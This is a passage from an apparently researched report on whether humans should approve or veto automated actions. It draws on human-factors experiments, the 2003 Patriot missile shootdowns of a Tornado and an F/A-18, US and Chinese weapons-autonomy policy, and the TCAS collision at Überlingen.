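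Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. Olson attributes the missed conflicts to poor feedback and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do. Pilots who distrust a system may have less practice in predicting it, which could explain why low trust contributed to poor detection even though one might expect distrustful pilots to check harder.

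The 2001 study tested approval only, so it doesn't show whether the same pilots would have caught more conflicts under a veto rule. Conflicts also occurred once per descent, far more often than in ordinary flying. People who see an error on every flight are likely to look harder than people who see one a year, so detection rates in ordinary flying could be lower.

The two studies show a problem with switching to a veto rule when the cockpit gets busy. Time pressure made pilots favour a veto, but it also made them worse at reviewing the machine's proposals. A veto rule would let the flight continue without waiting for the pilot, but it would also let through wrong actions that the pilot had no time to veto. Overriding the machine takes time too. Olson cites a study of pilots of computerised cockpits in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation concerned reprogramming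 it, and the rest concerned taking manual control.

### Exceptions in air traffic control

Under the 1990s "free flight" proposals, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this proposed role for controllers with a group of four working controllers (averaging 13.75 years' experience), a pilot and an airline dispatcher. The group received mock handbook pages containing the future rules and worked through invented incidents on a static radar picture.

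In the incident the paper reports in detail, two streams of traffic are crossing when one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Its crew had reported starting a climb just before the failure, and its altitude reporting has also failed, so nobody knows its altitude. The crew might land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to their home base.

One controller wanted to take control of every incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. Another said this would be "a mad scramble" and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. The next idea was to let the pilots choose their own moves but announce each one, which would give a busy controller too many messages. Controlling only the aircraft at the front would leave the ones behind them unpredictable and could steer aircraft into each other. A general warning about the silent aircraft would be of little use when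 nobody knew where it was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision displays. The group never reached a consensus.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, a controller has little evidence to justify restrictions, and would have to restrict many aircraft because she can't tell which ones the problem will affect. Later she has better evidence, but only enough time to instruct a few aircraft, and those instructions have to be drastic. She may not understand the situation until it is too late to act usefully.

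The controllers also had less information than a human at level 6 of the ten-level scale. Under free flight, nobody presents the controller with a proposal or starts a veto period, so she has to work out for herself that there is something to stop. The term "management by exception" covers both free flight and level 6.

Automatic alarms would only partly solve this. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a deviation in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that the people or machines in charge aren't handling it well. A computer can detect that two aircraft are getting close, but has much more trouble telling whether their pilots are managing the situation. An alarm with a fixed threshold therefore tends to sound too early to mean much or too late to help. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level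 after an engine failure. The crew had no clear sign of how much force it was applying, so when they switched it off, the force they needed on the controls surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Dekker and Woods recommend that a machine keep reporting how much difficulty it is having, so that the human can ask questions and prepare.

They also doubt that controllers would learn from experience when to intervene. A near miss after a late intervention pushes a controller to act sooner next time. But once she acts early, she no longer finds out whether the problem would have resolved itself, and she may gradually go back to waiting.

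This was an exploratory study with a single group and no hard time limit, so it identifies a problem but doesn't measure how often it would occur. The claim that training can't remove the double bind is an argument from the structure of the task. Dekker and Woods do have a real-world precedent in a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults escalate because they couldn't tell how intervening would interfere with the machine's attempts to correct them.

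### A thirty-second veto over weapons

A veto is easier to measure when it covers a named action and has a fixed window. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a schedule. The 12 participants were students, trainee officers and active-duty military personnel. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions, which differed in how often the mission changed.

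The software came in four versions, corresponding roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on the ten-level scale. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted periods when the participant would be overloaded and suggested changes to the schedule. The fourth armed and fired the weapons itself when preset conditions held. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared that let the participant veto it.

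The veto version performed best on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying friendly targets more often. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell report that participants with this version showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to go along with a machine without checking it enough. A score that adds up many routine successes can rank a rule highly even if the rule makes rare disasters more common.

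Participants did worst with the version that made suggestions. Those who saw its predictions tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones, when they only needed to fix the next conflict, and became overwhelmed. Performance fell as the level of automation rose from 2 to 4, then improved at level 6.

The sample was very small. Twelve people did two sessions each, so the 24 sessions gave about three for each combination of software and mission. The veto version also moved the firing from the human to the machine and made firing the default. Without an approval version, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

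Ruff and colleagues had earlier compared approval directly with a veto in studies where people supervised up to four simulated aircraft. According to Cummings and Mitchell, approval gave the best performance and awareness in the first of two studies, while the second found no difference. Those studies applied a single level of automation to the whole system, so it is hard to tell whether the rule mattered for steering, navigation or the mission itself.

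### Which part of the work the machine takes over

Endsley and Kaber tested the division of labour more systematically. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people carried out a demanding control task in which different combinations of human and computer monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it. The automation failed several times so that Endsley and Kaber could measure how well people recovered.

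Automating implementation helped performance most while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been implementing the decisions themselves. This matters for both approval and veto, since the machine carries out the action in either case. The pilots who failed to notice impossible altitudes after automatic loading had a similar problem, because the system had taken over a routine step that would have kept them informed.

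Automating the selection of an option lowered people's workload and raised their situation awareness, meaning their knowledge of what was happening and what would happen next, but it improved performance only slightly. Reserving the choice for a human therefore doesn't necessarily keep her better informed, and the effort of choosing may leave her less attention for everything else.

Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. A designer who lets a bank analyst add options to the program's list would need to check that this helps. The result comes from one laboratory task, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a bank.

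### One option or several

A larger experiment tested the number of options. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reported its results on performance and motivation, and *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) added the results on responsibility. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. After thirty seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle, and the screen highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, six actions replaced the video: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular location. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all, and a missing answer counted as an error.

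Participants could select one, two, four or all six actions, depending on their group. A simulated AI system had greyed out the others as unsafe. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

People with one selectable action were more accurate than any other group because that action was always right, so the choice could have been automated. They also decided faster. The regression estimates in the 2024 paper imply that by the ninth video they took about 2.9 seconds, while the other groups took 3.5 to 3.6 seconds. They found the task less demanding than people with four or six options did, but they felt less autonomous, and the gap in autonomy grew over the session.

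After the final crash, participants rated their responsibility for it on a seven-point scale. Those with a single option felt less responsible, and less able to have prevented the crash, than those in the other three groups. Nobody could have prevented it, whether they had one option or six. In this experiment, people felt more responsible when they had a choice, even though the choice made no difference to the outcome.

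Faas and colleagues found no significant differences between two, four and six options in overall accuracy, decision time or felt responsibility. They conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which offer the human no useful options. Since accuracy improved only when no choice was left, they ask whether such a task should require a human.

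The results don't establish that a list of six is as easy to use as a list of two. Faas and colleagues kept as options the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so going from six options to two removed mainly mistakes that few people would have made. The regression estimates also show a gap that isn't visible in the overall comparison. Accuracy with six options was about 15 percentage points lower than with two at the first of the repeated questionnaires and 20 points lower at the second, before the groups drew level at the third.

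Among people who had a choice, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each additional point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale. Feeling autonomous may help people decide well, but success may also have made participants feel more autonomous, since they learned after every video whether they had saved the drone.

The participants had no special training in drone supervision, and nothing real was at stake. More importantly for approval rules, the experiment hardly tested whether people reject a bad proposal. The single option was correct in nine of ten rounds, and in the tenth there was nothing better to choose. People in that group rejected the single option in 22 of about 700 decisions. Olson cites a less reassuring study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a complex flight-planning aid that did not account for where hazardous weather was heading.

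### Less time to decide

Every participant in the drone experiment had the same seven-second limit, so the experiment can't show what effect a longer or shorter limit would have had. Other studies have varied the time. Olson summarises a review of decision-making research, which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and give more weight to the sources they consider important. It also found that they stick to one strategy, and that they perform worse as a result of these changes.

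Recent experiments have tested whether people also rely more on AI advice under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, 28 participants gave judgements with and without time pressure. The experiment measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first judgement towards the machine's. It rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), a modest increase that does harm only where the advice is worse than the person's own judgement.

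*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes a design that can distinguish good reliance from bad. People at the United States Military Academy and members of the public identify partly or fully obscured aircraft in ten scenarios, with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. After giving a first answer, they see a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which is sometimes wrong.

On a much longer timescale, *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 programmers one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The experiment tested a new measure of reliance. The researchers cited seven earlier studies as evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on external tools, so they expected a valid measure to give the one-hour group higher scores. Using this experiment as further proof that time pressure increases reliance would therefore be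 circular.

### Which fields experimenters have varied

These experiments cover the parts of an allocation record very unevenly.

| Field | What researchers varied | What remains untested in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Actor type | Who loads a clearance; who generates, selects and implements options | Machines that approve or veto a human's decision |
| Option set | One, two, four or six selectable actions | Lists from which the machine has removed the only good option |
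| Veto window | Whether a veto exists | The length of the window |
| Notice | Text or graphic displays of a clearance | How far in advance the notice comes |
| Decision deadline | Seven or ten seconds; one or four hours; time pressure or none | Deadlines that the human has to work out for herself |
| Default on silence | Action or inaction, together with other changes | The default alone |

The most important gap is the effect of the default on silence, meaning what the system does when the user doesn't reply, because this default separates approval from veto in the cost model. The experiments by Ruff and colleagues come closest to testing it, but they compared whole systems and gave mixed results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) varied whether a software agent's action triggered a question to the user, not the default on silence.

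A direct test would give two groups the same proposals, displays and time limits. One group would be told that silence stops the action, and the other that silence lets it go ahead. Testing both groups with windows of different lengths, such as ten, thirty and sixty seconds, would show whether the default changes how often people answer and how many errors they catch. Wrong proposals would have to be rare, as they usually are at work, so the experiment would need many more decisions than the eight descents or ten videos in these studies.

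## The Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In one it holds fire until a person authorises a launch, and in the other it launches unless a person stops it. The crew can therefore use a switch to change what the system does when they don't respond, a setting that experimenters have rarely varied by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Accounts of the shootings disagree about whether anyone approved the launches.

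### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates a group of batteries, and an Air Force authority above it grants permission to engage. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how an engagement unfolds. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

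1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile.
2. The operators add outside information and context, and apply the rules of engagement, which state when they may fire.
3. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it.
4. While the missile is in flight, an operator can still abort it.

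Semi-automatic mode is therefore an approval rule, at level 5 of the ten-level scale, and automatic mode is a veto rule, at level 6. Switching to automatic mode changes what happens if the operator does nothing, and it also limits the operator's control in other ways. Hawley complains that the mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence what the system does next.

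Hawley traces this to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in air full of friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode and kept using it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

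### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

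The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically, and got no answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

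The display was wrong for two reasons. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The inquiry thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because it had lost power. The ground crew had tested it before the engines started and the navigator had checked the switches, but the cockpit had no warning for this kind of failure. The aircrew therefore didn't know they needed to follow the procedures for flying home without a working transponder.

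The Patriot crew also lacked information that other units had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wide view of the airspace. They could send Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry judged that with a better picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

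Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry summary doesn't name the engagement mode, but it describes a crew who had a minute "to decide whether to engage" and then launched, which fits an approval rule. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) likewise reports that US Central Command concluded the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. The British summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes. In context, the word means that the battery was working without proper links to its headquarters, not that it fired automatically.

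Other evidence suggests that the battery was in automatic mode. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders found a precaution that let the system "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that batteries were already using it. Neither the task force nor Hawley states which mode this battery was in. Hawley also refers to a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", so a battery may have been able to fire automatically at ballistic missiles while still needing approval for other targets. The battery more likely needed approval to fire at the Tornado, but the published evidence isn't conclusive.

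### The F/A-18, 2 April

As a precaution, commanders put the launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no battery could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. In effect, they had put an approval step in front of a veto rule, so a battery would not fire if nobody acted.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks ("ghost tracks"). The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic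 missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked on to a nearby F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

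On this account, the F/A-18 engagement ran under a veto rule. *Incident 445* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives a different version. According to its title, the pilot was killed "Upon Approval to Fire", and according to its description, an operator fired two missiles. The entry also attributes the Patriot system to the Navy, although the Army ran it. Hawley's account deserves more weight because he worked on the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the shootings and can explain how an order to prepare became a launch.

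The word "approval" still has some basis, because the missile could not have left the launcher without the director's order. But the director gave that order without knowing that the system would fire as soon as the order allowed it to.

### The two allocation records

| Field | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile, in self-defence | Launch at a supposed ballistic missile |
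| Actor type | The machine classified the target; the crew probably chose and approved the launch | The machine classified the target, chose to engage and fired; a human made the launchers ready |
| Option set | Engage or hold fire | Before launch: standby or ready. After launch: abort or let the missile continue |
| Veto window | Probably an approval rule, so no window | Veto rule; the window opened when the launchers became ready, and its length is unknown |
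| Notice | A missile symbol and no IFF reply; no wide air picture and no Mode 1 codes | A false missile track; the director did not realise that "ready" would lead to firing |
| Decision deadline | About one minute, because of the supposed missile's approach | Unknown; the supposed missile's flight would have fixed it |
| Default on silence | No launch, if the approval reading is right | No launch on standby; launch once ready |

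Better notice is the change most likely to have altered the outcome for the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the false classification and the engagement. Loading the Mode 1 codes might have helped less, because a transponder without power may not answer in any mode. A working link to headquarters would not have depended on the transponder.

Changing the engagement rule would probably not have saved the Tornado. In the cost model, approval and veto lead to different results only when nobody answers in time, and this crew apparently answered. If the battery was in automatic mode, an approval rule would have given the crew one more chance to refuse. But the target met every criterion they had learned to apply, so they would probably have approved the engagement.

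The system's default when no one responds is a more plausible cause of the F/A-18 shootdown. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have meant what the director thought it meant, and someone would have had to authorise the launch separately. A clear notice that the batteries were in automatic mode might have had the same effect, if the director had time to read it.

It is less certain that the humans would then have refused. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. They might have approved the launch a few seconds later. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considered the reprimand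 unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. A pause before launch could have saved the pilot if the board was right, but might only have delayed the same mistake if Hawley is.

### The argument for automatic fire

Carelessness only partly explains why the Army chose automatic mode. Hawley considers semi-automatic mode inadequate against ballistic missiles because they arrive so quickly and intercepting them involves so many steps. Several missiles at once could overwhelm a crew who had to approve each engagement. Although he criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, he supports using it against such attacks.

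Patriot also performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. A single miss can kill many people. In 1991, a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software caused that failure, so a faster rule would not have prevented it.

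In 2003, Patriots engaged ten tracks that the system had classified as ballistic missiles, nine of which were real, so *p*, the chance that a proposed launch is wrong, was about 0.1. Under the cost model, if people are equally attentive under both rules, requiring approval has the lower expected loss only when a wrong launch does more than nine times as much harm as a missed missile. Since a wrong launch could kill one pilot and a missed missile possibly dozens of soldiers, a veto rule for ballistic missiles is defensible. Ten engagements are too few for a reliable estimate, but *p* would have to be much higher to reverse the conclusion.

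That defence doesn't apply to anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado was the only target that Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile in 2003, so the war provided no correct launch to weigh against that error. A battery could reasonably use a different rule for each type of target.

The value of *p* also depends on how many friendly sorties a war involves for each enemy missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the thirty days that the Defense Science Board examined, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. If, for illustration, the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. With 200 enemy missiles and everything else the same, only one alarm in fifty would be wrong. The Board similarly considered the automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile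 attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, and wanted operators to have more control.

Giving operators more control would help only if they could use it well. According to *Machine Failing*, even experienced crews probably could not have reduced the risk much, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to override the computer. Staying alert is also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its formal mode.

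### What changed after the shootings

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force first moved approval much higher up the chain of command. Batteries could no longer engage anything, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers specifically authorised the shot. Authorisation often took longer than the time available to engage a ballistic missile, and Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

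The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But the Army did not make training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of errors kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

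The British inquiry's recommendations on identification included research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of transponder failure. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out the recommendations.

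The Defense Science Board called for a repair to Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. *Machine Failing* gives a similar example from the Patriot itself. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told crews about it in training. The study attributes this to a development process in which operators try the system only when it is nearly finished and changes are expensive. It argues that the later upgrades to software and displays did not change that process.

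### What current policy requires

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 (last revised in 2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It doesn't specify whether humans approve or veto the use of force, and it sets no minimum time to decide, no set of options and no duty to notify. Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, that rule had little effect, and officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

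In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would go further. Weapon systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The military would also have to record how each system selects targets. The monitoring requirement comes close to a duty of notice, and the intervention requirement amounts to a right of veto. But the draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, doesn't set how long an operator must have to use that veto. Its firmest rule limits who may decide, forbidding the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

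The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than replacing them.

The United States and China have been even less specific. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

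Neither wording distinguishes approval from veto, or mentions time, options or information. "Involved" would cover both the crew who fired at the Tornado and the director who readied the launchers without meaning to fire. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

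## Collision avoidance in airliners and fighter aircraft

The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Two airliners on a collision course have about 35 seconds left when their collision-avoidance computers issue an instruction, and a fighter diving at the ground may have only a second or two left to recover. Engineers divided the decision differently in the two kinds of aircraft. In airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) chooses a manoeuvre and a pilot carries it out. In the F-16, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) chooses the manoeuvre, flies it and then returns control to the pilot, though the pilot can override it.

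### How two aircraft agree on up and down

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Each aircraft's unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their positions and altitudes. It then estimates the time until each one is closest. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that the alarm depends on time because a fast jet at any given distance leaves the pilots less time than a slow propeller aircraft.

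The German accident investigators describe the sequence at cruising altitude in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

1. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, both crews hear "Traffic, traffic". They look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre yet.
2. At about 35 seconds, each unit chooses between up and down. According to slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it looks for a direction that gives enough vertical distance (300 to 700 feet). If both directions would, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude.
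3. The units exchange their choices over a data link, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.
4. Each crew hears an instruction, such as "Climb, climb". The pilot has five seconds to start the manoeuvre, which calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.
5. If that isn't enough, TCAS tells the pilot to increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute, and allows 2.5 seconds for a response.

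This time budget is long enough for a human to respond. A pilot who starts the maneuver after five seconds, with the gentle acceleration that TCAS assumes, moves the aircraft about 700 feet before the paths meet.

In 2002, an air traffic controller learned of a TCAS manoeuvre only when the crew reported it by radio. Once an aircraft left its assigned altitude to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from the aircraft that the manoeuvre affected, so responsibility could shift before the controller knew about it.

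### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

That night, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts, and he didn't know the warning was off. A delayed Airbus took up most of his attention. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him, but couldn't get through.

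The controller had until 21:33:49 to order one of the aircraft to descend if they were to stay the required 1,000 feet apart. He gave the order a minute late. The table follows the BFU reconstruction, with times in UTC.

| Time | Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Hears "Traffic, traffic" | Hears "Traffic, traffic"; the copilot has left his seat | Has not noticed the conflict |
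| 21:34:49 | 43 | Hears the order and starts to descend before it ends | Can hear the order on the same frequency | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the captain begins within about two seconds | Finishes the order |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | Copilot: "It says climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Starting to descend | Has had no reply |
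| 21:35:03 | 29 | Acknowledges the repeated order | Descending | Repeats the order, then reports the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | Descending | TCAS: "Increase descent"; the captain complies | Still thinks the Boeing is at 36,000 feet |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | Descending | Reports "TCAS descent" | Misses the report while dealing with the Airbus |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the copilot again points out the instruction | Descending | Radar first clearly shows the Boeing's descent, but he is no longer watching |
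| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | Still occupied with the Airbus |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. They would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found that the first TCAS instructions would have separated them safely if both crews had obeyed. If instead the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, and the Tupolev had flown the path it did, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing.

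The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. The controller's order to descend came first, and the nose was already going down when TCAS announced "Climb". The instructor, who was in command, trusted the order, and the copilot who twice drew attention to TCAS had no official role on that flight. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to their airline the pilots had never experienced a TCAS alert in flight.

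Their manual was also ambiguous. It called keeping a lookout and obeying air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The international rules were ambiguous too. One document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, while the operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller's instructions took priority.

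The controller repeated his order without knowing that TCAS had just told the Tupolev to climb. A computer in Zurich sounded an alarm at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it. The Boeing crew reported their TCAS instruction 23 seconds after receiving it, because the captain was alone at the controls and the frequency was busy. The radar picture updated only every twelve seconds, so watching the screen more closely would have helped the controller very little.

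Three countries published objections in the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev crew couldn't follow TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. But the controller's message came about sixteen seconds after the TCAS instruction "Climb, climb", so it can't explain their first decision. Russia also argued that the Boeing crew had heard the controller's orders and could have avoided the collision. But the captain would have had to work out which aircraft the orders concerned and then disobey a TCAS instruction he had been trained to follow.

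Switzerland wanted the report to list the Tupolev's descent below its assigned 35,000 feet as a further cause. If the Tupolev had levelled off there, the aircraft might have missed each other, but only by about 110 feet. Bahrain wanted more emphasis on management's failure to plan for the night's technical work. A second controller might well have noticed the conflict in time. But TCAS exists for cases in which air traffic control has failed, and it could work only if both crews knew that its instructions took priority over the controller's.

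The controller had the right to order a descent, and TCAS was designed to issue a climb instruction. An allocation record for either decision alone would not have revealed this conflict. When two actors can give instructions for the same action, the entry for actor type must also show which actor's instruction takes priority.

### Who comes first

The collision revealed that countries were giving pilots different advice on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed, according to FlightGlobal. In October 2002, the German investigators urged the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO and national authorities then gave TCAS precedence, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023).

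Drozdowski explains in *ACAS Bulletin 22* that pilots must now obey the controller until TCAS issues an avoidance instruction, and must then follow TCAS even if the controller disagrees. The initial "Traffic, traffic" warning doesn't change who is in charge. A stall warning takes precedence over TCAS, so a pilot shouldn't lose control of the aircraft to follow an instruction to climb. A pilot who can't comply with TCAS must still never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

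This leaves pilots with much less discretion than an ordinary approval rule would. The investigators accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for making it than TCAS does. EUROCONTROL also warns that a crew who ignore a coordinated instruction limit what the other aircraft's TCAS can do, and may leave both aircraft worse off than if their own had no TCAS.

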